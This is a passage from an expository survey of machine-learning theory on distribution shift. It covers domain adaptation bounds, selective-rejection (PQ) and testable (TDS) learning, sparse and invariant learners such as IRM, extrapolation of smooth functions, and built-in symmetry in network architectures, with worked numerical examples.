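If there is no shift and the best hypothesis errs 5 per cent of the time, λ is 10 per cent. The older bound then allows that hypothesis an error of 15 per cent, and the new one allows an error of 10 per cent plus s for a hypothesis that meets the condition. In the red-pixel example, every hypothesis disagrees with at least one of x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ on at least half the test photographs, so s is at least one half. A learner can reach that minimum by tossing a coin for each yellow-pixel photograph.

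Some engineers have tried to reduce the divergence through training. In domain-adversarial learning, as Zhao describes it, one part of a network learns the task while another learns to predict from the network's internal representation whether an input came from the training or the test distribution. The network adjusts the representation to make this prediction harder. But making the two distributions alike can destroy information about the labels. Suppose half the training photographs and 90 per cent of the test photographs show cats. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses it will label the same share of photographs "cat" in both. Its error rates on the two distributions must therefore add up to at least 40 per cent, so λ is at least 0.4 even though the divergence is zero.

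### What no learner can guarantee

A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning. Many methods instead assume covariate shift, because people often have good reason to think the labelling rule has not changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked whether covariate shift could replace either condition for a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test data.

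| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee learning? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Small divergence and covariate shift | No |
| Small λ and covariate shift | No |

The counterexample for small divergence with covariate shift uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The training distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points and the test distribution is uniform over the even-numbered ones. H again contains the thresholds. Every interval contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even points, so half the divergence is only 0.001.

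Now let every training label be 0, and consider two possible worlds, one where the even-numbered points all have the label 0 and one where they all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no point has one label in training and another at test. The learner receives the same data in both. Whatever labels it predicts for the even-numbered points, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it gets half or more of the test inputs wrong. λ is 0 in one world and almost 1 in the other, but no one can tell which without test labels.

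The red-pixel class is an example of small λ with covariate shift, because λ is 0 and each photograph has the same label in both distributions, whichever of the two rules is true.

Nobody expects real labels to alternate between neighbouring points, but ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Assuming that the two distributions have the same support is not enough, because the argument still works if each distribution gives a tiny probability to the other's points. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even with very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related and a small class that contains a perfect hypothesis for the test task. They also describe settings in which most of these examples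 can be unlabelled test inputs, which are usually cheap to collect.

Reweighting, too, can do harm when its assumptions fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples, here with specific numbers. Training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. Each hypothesis predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. All the test inputs lie above 0.9. Without weights, the learner puts the threshold at 0.7, which minimises training errors, so it predicts 0 for every test input. With weights, only the training inputs above 0.9 count, so it predicts 1. Weighting therefore cuts the test error from 100 per cent to zero if the test labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if they are 0. The training labels and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases.

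A few labelled test examples reduce the dependence on untestable assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider a learner that minimises α times its error on a small labelled test sample plus 1 − α times its error on the large training sample. The same mixture of true risks differs from the test risk by at most (1 − α)(½ div(D, D′) + λ). A larger α shrinks this difference but makes the learner rely more on the small sample. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values of α did better than using only one sample or weighting all examples equally.

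### Learners that may decline to answer

Without test labels, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes, a guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about structure or a learner that does not commit itself on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues took the latter course in 2020 with PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q (here D and D′). The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It returns a classifier h and a selector, which accepts or rejects each input. With high probability, both of these must hold:

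P′(the selector accepts x and h mislabels it) ≤ ε

P(the selector rejects x) ≤ ε

The labelling rule must stay the same, but the test distribution D′ can be anything. The guarantee limits errors on the test distribution but rejections on the training distribution. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a low rejection rate on test inputs is impossible to guarantee in general, because they may be nothing like the training inputs. The limit on training rejections still stops the learner from rejecting everything. If the learner rejects at most a fraction ε of training inputs, and no event is more than B times as likely at test as in training, then it rejects at most a fraction Bε of test inputs.

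Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier that fits the training data. It then searches the hypothesis class for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and rejects those inputs. The search takes most of the computation. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the algorithm relies on a subroutine for empirical risk minimisation, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

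### Testing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. In their model, known as TDS learning, the learner either accepts the test distribution as a whole and returns a classifier, or rejects it. With high probability, the classifier's test error must be at most ε if the learner accepts, and the learner must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. The guarantee assumes nothing about the test inputs, but the efficient algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent random bits.

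The main test compares moments, which are averages of products of features. The learner estimates every moment up to degree k on the test inputs and rejects if any is far from its value on the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

This works for any class in which each hypothesis f lies between two low-degree polynomials,

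p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

whose squared difference is small on average in training. That squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the polynomials are also close together on the test distribution. The function f is still between them there, because the inequality holds for every input, including those never seen in training. The fitted polynomial is close to f in training, and the same reasoning shows that it remains close at test.

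The number of moments to check rises steeply with the degree. With 100 features, there are 5,150 moments up to degree 2 and about 4.6 million up to degree 4. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan found a more efficient test for halfspaces, which label an input according to which side of a flat boundary it is on. If the training data locate the boundary very precisely, the learner only has to check that few test inputs fall in the narrow zone where the label is still uncertain. If nearly all the training labels are the same, the data do not locate the boundary, so the learner uses low-degree moments to check that the same label will also dominate at test.

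None of these tests uses test labels, so they cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. In the more general version of TDS learning, where no hypothesis need be perfect, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that it must depend on λ in some way. They also show that certification can take much longer than ordinary learning. One example is the class of monotone functions of n bits, whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. For a fixed error, known algorithms learn these functions without shift in time roughly 2^√n, but every TDS learner for them needs time exponential in n.

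### Which classes are affordable

Rejecting the whole test set because part of it looks strange seems much cruder than rejecting single inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with no assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient TDS learner for a class yields an efficient PQ learner for it. (Earlier work had shown the converse.) When a TDS learner rejects, it has in effect told training inputs from test inputs, though perhaps only slightly better than chance on any single input. The proof amplifies this slight advantage until it has divided the inputs into three kinds of region:

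- regions where the TDS learner accepts, in which the PQ learner uses its classifier
- regions containing mainly test inputs, which the PQ learner rejects
- regions containing mainly training inputs, where any answer will do because few test inputs fall there

PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be at least as hard as some problems that most theorists consider intractable, and the equivalence implies that TDS learning of halfspaces is too. An efficient algorithm therefore needs either a well-behaved training distribution or more information. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that the learner has enough information if it can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

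Progress has been quick under assumptions about the training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for classes such as halfspaces. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended them to further classes, including DNFs, which are rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …". Its algorithm fits a classifier to the training data, then looks at inputs that the classifier gives the same label and searches for low-degree polynomials whose averages over those inputs are much larger in the test data than in the training data. It rejects the test inputs that cause the difference and repeats.

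The averages need not match exactly, and often they can't. If the training inputs are spread over −1 to 1 and the test inputs over 0 to 1, the moments differ, but a learner that rejects few training inputs must accept nearly all the test inputs. The algorithm therefore requires only that the test averages be at most some multiple of the training averages, much like the ratio B.

When no hypothesis fits both distributions perfectly, the learner has to trade errors against rejections. If it may reject a fraction η of the training inputs, its error bound includes the training errors of h* and of the best training hypothesis, both divided by η. If η = 0.1 and both training errors are 1 per cent, these terms alone add up to 20 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some such trade-off is unavoidable, giving examples in which a training error of 1 per cent for h* forces either the error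 rate or the rejection rate up to the order of 10 per cent.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks, which predict a number instead of a class. The table gives running times for n features, where O(·) hides constants and Õ(·) also hides logarithmic factors.

| Class | Model | Training inputs | Running time |
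|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | TDS | log-concave (a family that includes the normal distribution) | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, perfect labels | TDS | normal | n^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces, imperfect labels | TDS | normal or random bits | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | TDS | random bits | n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | TDS | bounded, with a condition on the tails | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
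| DNFs of size s, fixed error and rejection rates | PQ | random bits | n^O(log² s) |

Ignoring constants, imperfect labels raise the exponent of n for halfspaces from about 2.3 to 100 when ε is 0.1. Part of this increase is probably unavoidable. For a stricter form of TDS learning, Stavropoulos proves that any algorithm in a broad family that includes gradient descent needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

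The networks are also small compared with those used in practice. For ReLU networks, the running time contains a factor exponential in the width of the first hidden layer and doubly exponential in the depth. With two hidden layers, 256 units in the first, and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 2^160,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

A harmless change can also make a learner reject test data. In the red-pixel example, the average of x₂ changes from 0 in training to 1 at test, so a learner that compares moments rejects the test set. A PQ learner with the class {x₁, x₁ XOR x₂} must reject almost every test photograph, because any label it assigned would be wrong under one of the two rules. To classify these photographs with a guarantee, a learner needs an assumption about which features can affect the label.

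## What can be proved when only a few features or causes matter?

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the correct label depends on only a few features of the input. This lets them prove a guarantee that covers the red-pixel example, where bounds that compare whole distributions give none.

### A guarantee for sparse hypotheses

Suppose each input has n features. A hypothesis h is k-sparse if the set of features its output depends on, Feat(h), has at most k members. The designer fixes a base class of functions of k features, with VC dimension d, and the learner may apply any of these functions to any k of the n features. The true labelling function f is one of the resulting hypotheses.

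The theorem requires a sample of

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse hypothesis h in the class that makes no mistakes on the sample then satisfies

P′(h ≠ f) ≤ ε

for every test distribution D′ that agrees with D on the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f). To agree, the features in A must have the same joint distribution in training and at test. There are at most 2k of them. All the others can change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training.

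Whether h and f disagree about an input depends only on the features in A, which have the same distribution under D and D′, so P′(h ≠ f) = P(h ≠ f). The right-hand side is the risk of h on the training distribution, which is below ε by the classical VC theorem.

What remains is to work out the cost of searching for the right features. For any fixed choice of k features, the learner has one copy of the base class, and there are at most nᵏ such choices. Suppose that all the copies together shatter s inputs. They then produce all 2ˢ labellings, so at least one copy must produce 2ˢ/nᵏ of them. But Sauer's lemma says that the number of labellings from one copy grows only as a power of s, so s cannot be very large. Aaronson and colleagues obtain

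VC dimension of the k-sparse class ≤ 4d + 10k ln n.

With a million features and halfspaces in five features as the base class, k = 5 and d = 6, so the bound is 4 × 6 + 10 × 5 × 13.8, or just under 715. Halfspaces that may use all the features have a VC dimension of 1,000,001. Another million features would add only 35 to the bound for sparse halfspaces. The constants in that bound are also larger than necessary, since putting these numbers directly into Sauer's lemma gives a limit of about 130.

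In the red-pixel example, a learner with k = 1 cannot choose h = x₁ XOR x₂ because it uses two features. The learner returns f = x₁ instead. The distribution of x₁ is the same in training and at test, and the guarantee holds even though every pixel in that corner has changed colour.

With k = 2, the learner can choose either f or h, and both fit the sample. If it returns f, the guarantee still holds. If it returns h, then A includes x₂, which is always 0 in training and always 1 at test, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and h gets every test photograph wrong. The two distributions therefore have to agree on the features of the learned hypothesis as well as on those of the truth. The learner does not need to know which features the truth uses, but two hypotheses that fit the same sample may be safe on different sets of test distributions.

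### Features that match only roughly

Exact agreement is rare, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for approximate agreement. They use the weight ratio,

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/P′(E) over all events E with P′(E) ≥ ε,

which is low if something fairly common at test was rare in training. If the weight ratio for the features in A is at least r, the theorem holds with rε in place of ε in the sample size. Ignoring the logarithm, the learner needs 1/r times as many examples.

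Restricting the ratio to A can greatly reduce the amount of data the learner needs. In the earlier example of 100 independent features, each with one value that becomes 1.1 times as likely at test, some inputs became about 13,800 times as likely. If the truth and the learned hypothesis use only ten of those features between them, the largest ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so the learner needs about 2.6 times as much data instead of 13,800 times as much.

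When no hypothesis is perfect, the guarantee becomes

R′(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training risk in the class, λ is again the lowest sum of training and test risk, and A now contains the features of h and of the hypothesis that achieves λ. If opt is 1 per cent, λ is 3 per cent and r is 1/2.6, the test risk is at most 10.4 per cent plus ε. As with the older bounds that contain λ, nobody can evaluate this one without test labels.

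### Who chooses the features?

How sparse a hypothesis is depends on which features the learner receives. In Goodman's reversal, the learner receives z = x₁ XOR x₂ in place of x₁, and the bad hypothesis is the sparser one. Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner always observes the world through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, and do not claim to escape this problem.

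Assuming that only a few features matter is reasonable for a table with columns for age, occupation and hours worked. It is much less reasonable for photographs, where the raw features are pixels and no five pixels distinguish a cat from a dog. A classifier that depends on thousands of pixels has a guarantee only if the joint distribution of those pixels stays the same, which removes most of the theorem's advantage.

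Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by replacing features with directions. A subspace junta is a function of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n inputs to k weighted sums and g computes the label from those sums. The first layer of a neural network takes such weighted sums. A subspace junta remains one when the data are rotated, whereas a sparse function can become one that uses every feature. The guarantee extends to subspace juntas if the training and test distributions agree after projection onto the directions used by h and f.

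There are infinitely many directions to search, so the counting argument no longer works, and the VC dimension can be infinite even if g is a single fixed function. For example, suppose g(u) is 1 if u, rounded down, is odd, and 0 otherwise, and the points lie at 2, 4, 8 and so on along the first axis. A direction of length 1 whose first coordinate is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625, gives the first three points the labels 1, 0 and 1, because their weighted sums are 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5. Each doubling moves the next binary digit into the units place, so a suitable direction exists for any labels on any number of points.

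The VC dimension is finite if g combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of limited degree, as networks with ReLU units do. But it grows in proportion to n, and Aaronson and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. With a million inputs and a single unknown direction, halfspaces through the origin already have a VC dimension of a million, compared with 715 for five unknown features from a known list, so a good list of features can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

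### Can anyone check the agreement?

Someone with unlabelled test inputs can compare the training and test distributions of the features that h uses. But the theorem also involves the features that f uses, which are unknown.

In the photographs of cats on sofas and dogs on grass, for example, shape and background are one feature each, so a learner with k = 1 may return either. Suppose it returns the background, and in the test photographs the cats are on grass and the dogs on sofas. Half the photographs still show sofas, so a check on the background alone misses the change in the joint distribution of background and shape. A cautious learner could require the features of h to keep their joint distribution with every other set of k features, but it would then also reject the harmless yellow pixel.

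In an appendix, Aaronson and colleagues examined sparsity on 2024 census data. They trained a linear model (logistic regression) to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on Texans. The data covered 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas, all in the 30 most common occupations. Each person had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task. A penalty on the size of the weights set many of them to exactly zero, and the researchers varied its strength. The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent, averaged over five random splits. It reports balanced accuracy, which counts high and low earners equally as groups.

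| Columns used (average) | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 52 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 701 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 100 columns, while held-out accuracy in California hardly changed beyond that point. Around the same point, the models began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states.

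This supports the theorem less than it appears to. Aaronson and colleagues say that they compared columns one at a time and did not verify the condition on joint distributions. Most of the loss in Texas came at the end of the range, where the number of columns barely changed. Between the last two rows, the models used about one more column and lost 1.7 points. The weaker penalty there also allows larger weights, which may explain more of the loss than the number of features does.

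### Learning what stays the same

A learner cannot use sparsity to choose between shape and background, because both are simple and both fit the data. Having data from several sources sometimes helps. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pictures from two countries, with 80 per cent of the cows on green pasture in one and 90 per cent in the other. The link between cows and grass varies from country to country, while the link between cows and their shape does not, but a learner loses this information if it shuffles all the pictures together.

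Arjovsky and colleagues call each source an environment. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal on top of Φ in every environment e.

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ means that w takes the output of Φ as its input. Solving this exactly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version multiplies the output of a network Φ by a number w, fixed at 1, and checks whether any environment would prefer a different number:

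minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + κ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ],

where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

A numerical example from the same paper, similar to the earlier one with X₁ and X₂, shows what the penalty does. Let

X₁ = noise with variance σ²,  Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,  X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y from its cause, X₁, and its effect, X₂. The training data come from two environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear predictions are as follows.

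| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.000 X₁ | 1.000 X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0.952 X₂ | 0.976 X₂ |
| Both | 0.091 X₁ + 0.909 X₂ | 0.048 X₁ + 0.952 X₂ |

Only the rule that uses the cause is the same in both environments. Empirical risk minimisation on equal amounts of data from each gives 0.0625 X₁ + 0.9375 X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. The slope for this rule is +0.59 in the first and −0.59 in the second, so its predictions are slightly too large in one and slightly too small in the other. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data but not in the IRM penalty, which squares them first.

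Both slopes are zero for the rule "predict X₁". The only other linear rule with that property always predicts 0 and has twice the error. With a large enough κ, the learner therefore ends up close to predicting X₁.

Predicting from X₁ alone is much less accurate in training, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20. As in the earlier example, it helps if the link between Y and X₂ changes, because the pooled rule's error can then grow without limit while the error from using X₁ stays the same. Minimising the error in the worst training environment would not have helped. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to weighting the environments differently, and here any such weighting produces a rule that still relies mostly on X₂.

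The researchers also tested IRM on coloured MNIST digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no classifier could exceed 75 per cent accuracy from the shapes alone. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 per cent of the images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 per cent at test. IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent at test, not far below the 73.0 per cent test accuracy of a network that saw only grey images.

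### How many environments are enough?

Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature, and two environments were enough to expose it. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed what happens when there is more than one. In their model, each label comes with some invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. When the learner observes a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant rule if and only if there are more than dₑ environments, apart from degenerate cases.

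IRM can fail when it has too few training environments. Suppose two features of the background separate cats from dogs by 2 units and 1 unit in the first environment, and by 1 unit and 2 units in the second, with equal noise throughout. Neither feature's link to the label is stable, but their sum separates the classes by 3 units in both environments, so a classifier that uses the sum passes the invariance test. It also has a lower training risk than one that uses the invariant features alone, so IRM selects it. In a new environment where the separations are −2 and −1, the sum favors the wrong class.

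Finding such a combination with E environments means solving E linear equations in dₑ unknowns, which is generally possible when E is no larger than dₑ. Photographs have a great many background properties, but few datasets come from more than a handful of sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that about as many environments as inputs are enough in the linear case. They called this result pessimistic because two environments had been enough in their experiments.

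For non-linear representations, adding training environments may not help unless they nearly cover the possible test environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs typical of a training environment and behaves like ordinary empirical risk minimisation on all others. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training input in a trillion, so the IRM penalty is practically zero. Yet in an environment far enough from all the training environments, it relies on the environmental features for nearly every input. If their link to the label is reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time. Like similar constructions, this shows that the objective permits a bad solution, but not that training would find it.

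### Comparison with ordinary training

Domain generalisation is the study of learning from several environments to perform well in a new one. By 2020 researchers had developed dozens of algorithms for it and tested them on different datasets with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including plain empirical risk minimisation on the pooled data, under equal conditions on seven image datasets. The comparison involved training 45,900 networks.

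They found that the results depended heavily on how a researcher chooses settings such as penalty strength. A researcher with no data from the test environment can only compare settings on held-out data from the training environments, or leave out one training environment at a time and test on that. An "oracle" that chooses settings by their accuracy in the test environment is not available in practice, but it shows what better choices could achieve. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

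| How the settings were chosen | All datasets, plain training | All datasets, IRM | All datasets, best algorithm | Coloured MNIST, plain training | Coloured MNIST, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One environment left out at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. On coloured MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage, but only with the oracle, because using colour improves a network's accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The designer must therefore already know roughly how strong to make an invariance penalty, and the training data alone were not enough to determine this.

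Plain training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, its accuracy was 67.5 per cent, compared with the previous best of 65.5 per cent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning explain the improvement, and that rival methods might gain from the same changes.

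The benchmark is a fair test of whether these algorithms help on common image datasets, but a poor test of the idea behind IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that coloured MNIST is the only one of its seven datasets in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. In the others it probably changes only the images, for instance from photographs to cartoons, so a method for discarding unstable correlations has little to gain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues later made a similar complaint about most of the benchmarks they audited.

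Later researchers have tried to repair the method or apply it to new tasks. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties do harm by raising the training error, so it minimises the penalty only among solutions that already fit the data. This would not help in the example with X₁ and X₂, where the invariant rule has more than ten times the training error of the pooled rule. *Moment Alignment* (2025) still used plain training as the standard baseline, and it cites a proof that a related approach, making the gradients of different environments agree, does not guarantee a low test loss. IRM now often serves as a baseline too, as in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026). In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note that these methods were designed mainly for classifying images and tables, and they apply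 the idea to language models that learn to reason from the output of other models. Theorists are still asking how much data such learning requires, as the titles of *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) indicate.

Arjovsky wrote in 2019 that a useful assumption must be approximately true in real problems and strong enough to improve generalisation when it holds. Invariance seems to be approximately true fairly often, but on the evidence so far, it is rarely strong enough to improve generalisation with only a handful of environments.

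### Very smooth functions

Sparsity and invariance limit which inputs can affect the answer. Another approach is to limit how the answer varies with the inputs, for example by requiring the function to be holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and has a derivative there. Such a function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its exact values on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere else. It therefore cannot follow one rule until 2030 and another afterwards, as "grue" does.

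Real data are finite and noisy, however, and small errors grow quickly outside the training range. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, describe the case of one input. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over −1 to 1, the test inputs reach as far as ω, and the learner fits a polynomial of degree n. Its training error can then grow by a factor of up to about

n · ζⁿ,  where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

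For ω = 1.25, ζ is 2. With degree 20, going 25 per cent beyond the training range can magnify an error about 20 million times.

This need not rule out accurate extrapolation, because the polynomial itself becomes more accurate as its degree n rises. Without noise, its error shrinks like ρ⁻ⁿ, where ρ measures how far into the complex numbers the function extends. The error outside the training range is therefore of the order of n(ζ/ρ)ⁿ, which goes to zero only if ζ is less than ρ. This condition can be strict even for a function with a smooth graph, such as 1/(1 + 25x²). That function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i, so ρ is only about 1.22 and the guarantee extends only to ω = 1.02. Even when ζ is less than ρ, the learner has to keep the degree low to control the noise, and the error then falls much more slowly as the polynomial budget grows.

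The main results of Adcock and colleagues are for functions with many inputs, or infinitely many, that become smoother in the later ones. The learner sees m examples with every input between −1 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for noise, the error at every point of a larger box is at most of the order of

m^(1 − 1/p),

where a smaller p, between 0 and 1, means a faster rate and requires a smoother function. If every input may range from −ω to ω, the rate is the same as inside the training box as long as

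ω < (q + 1/q)/2,  with q = (1 + s)^(p/(2−p)),

where s is a measure of the function's overall smoothness. Take s = 7. With p = 1/2 the error falls in proportion to 1/m, and the test box can be up to 1.25 times as wide as the training box. With p = 2/3 the error falls only in proportion to 1/√m, but the test box can be up to 1.59 times as wide.

The test distribution can be anything within the larger box, and it may give the training box no probability. Bounds that add a term for the distance between the two distributions cannot give this guarantee, because that term does not shrink as the learner gets more data. For some functions, the permitted range grows without limit for later inputs, though the error then falls more slowly.

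Adcock and colleagues make a strong assumption, that the function being learned is holomorphic. They have in mind problems from physics and engineering, where the solutions of many differential equations are holomorphic in the equations' parameters. The assumption excludes a label that jumps from "cat" to "dog". Their estimator is also impractical, because it has to fit a separate model for each of a vast collection of sets of polynomials and keep the best. They prove the same rates for neural networks, but only for ones designed to imitate those polynomials, with most of the weights restricted to particular values. In their experiments, more ordinary networks also extrapolated. One learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another learned to solve the equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error outside the training range kept falling as the data grew, though more slowly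 than the error inside it.

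## What does architecture settle about inputs unlike the training data?

An architecture excludes some functions regardless of the training data, so it can determine some of a network's outputs outside the training support. It does this most directly when the designer builds in a symmetry.

### Symmetry

Let g be a transformation of the input, such as rotating a photograph by 90 degrees. A function f is invariant to g if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so the output transforms with the input. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, study a task that needs both, because rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces on its atoms.

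Suppose that the true labelling rule f and the network h are both invariant to g. The training photographs are upright, and the test photographs come from the same source but are turned by g. Then

R′(h) = P( h(g·x) ≠ f(g·x) ) = P( h(x) ≠ f(x) ) = R(h).

A rotation-invariant network has the same error on rotated photographs as on upright ones, even if the training distribution gives rotated photographs zero probability. Any bound on the training risk therefore also bounds the test risk. This is consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, where the divergence is zero for a class of invariant networks because any two of them disagree exactly as often on rotated photographs as on upright ones.

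The same equation forces errors when the symmetry is false. Suppose that every 9 looks exactly like an upside-down 6. A network that is invariant to half-turns must give both digits the same label, so if they are equally common, it mislabels at least half of them. If all ten digits are equally common, its overall error rate is at least 10 per cent, however much data it is trained on. Requiring exact invariance only to small turns does not avoid this error, because six turns of 30 degrees make a half-turn.

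Some true symmetries are hard to build into an architecture. A cat is still a cat when it turns away from the camera, but it rotates in three dimensions and the photograph is flat. Two cats with identical faces may have different markings on their backs, so a photograph of the face does not determine the photograph from behind. No function g maps the first photograph to the second, so the designer has no g to put into the equation. If the input were a list of three-dimensional coordinates, g would be a matrix multiplication. A network given only photographs has to learn such rotations from examples.

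Even simple symmetries hold only approximately in practice. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found violations in networks designed to be equivariant. It attributes these mainly to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid reappears as a false, coarser pattern. Model size, the amount of data and the training method could matter more for equivariance than the architecture. All types of network were less equivariant on test and out-of-distribution data than on their training data.

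### Learning a symmetry from examples

The usual alternative is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples with the appropriate labels. A network with built-in invariance to n transformations treats all n versions of an input as one example, so theorists predict that it needs only about 1/n as much data. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) remarks that researchers cite this prediction more often than they measure it.

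Augmentation provides evidence only about the transformations it includes. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over every orientation closed the gap in task performance, although the network never became exactly equivariant. But engineers often augment over only some orientations, and a plain fully connected network has no built-in way to extend the symmetry to orientations absent from its training data.

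Transformers seem better suited to inputs unlike the training data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise ten kinds of object from points on their surfaces. In one experiment, they trained it on small shifts, rotations or changes of scale and tested it on larger ones. The transformer remained largely invariant, although shifts were harder than rotations. On rotations it was nearly as accurate as PointNet, a network with dedicated modules for realigning shapes. DeepSets, a simpler network without such modules, was barely more accurate than guessing on large shifts.

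The reason lies in how a transformer compares points. It gives each pair a score, xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the points' coordinates and B is a matrix of learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to

|xᵢ| · |xⱼ| · cos(angle between them).

Rotating the whole object changes neither the lengths nor the angle, so the score stays the same for every rotation, including those absent from training. In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the pattern of scores barely changed when the researchers rotated new objects. The architecture makes an invariant solution easy to learn but doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it. The transformer needed many more augmented copies to learn transformations that change angles, such as shearing, and its accuracy on them stayed lower.

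### Does built-in symmetry pay at large scale?

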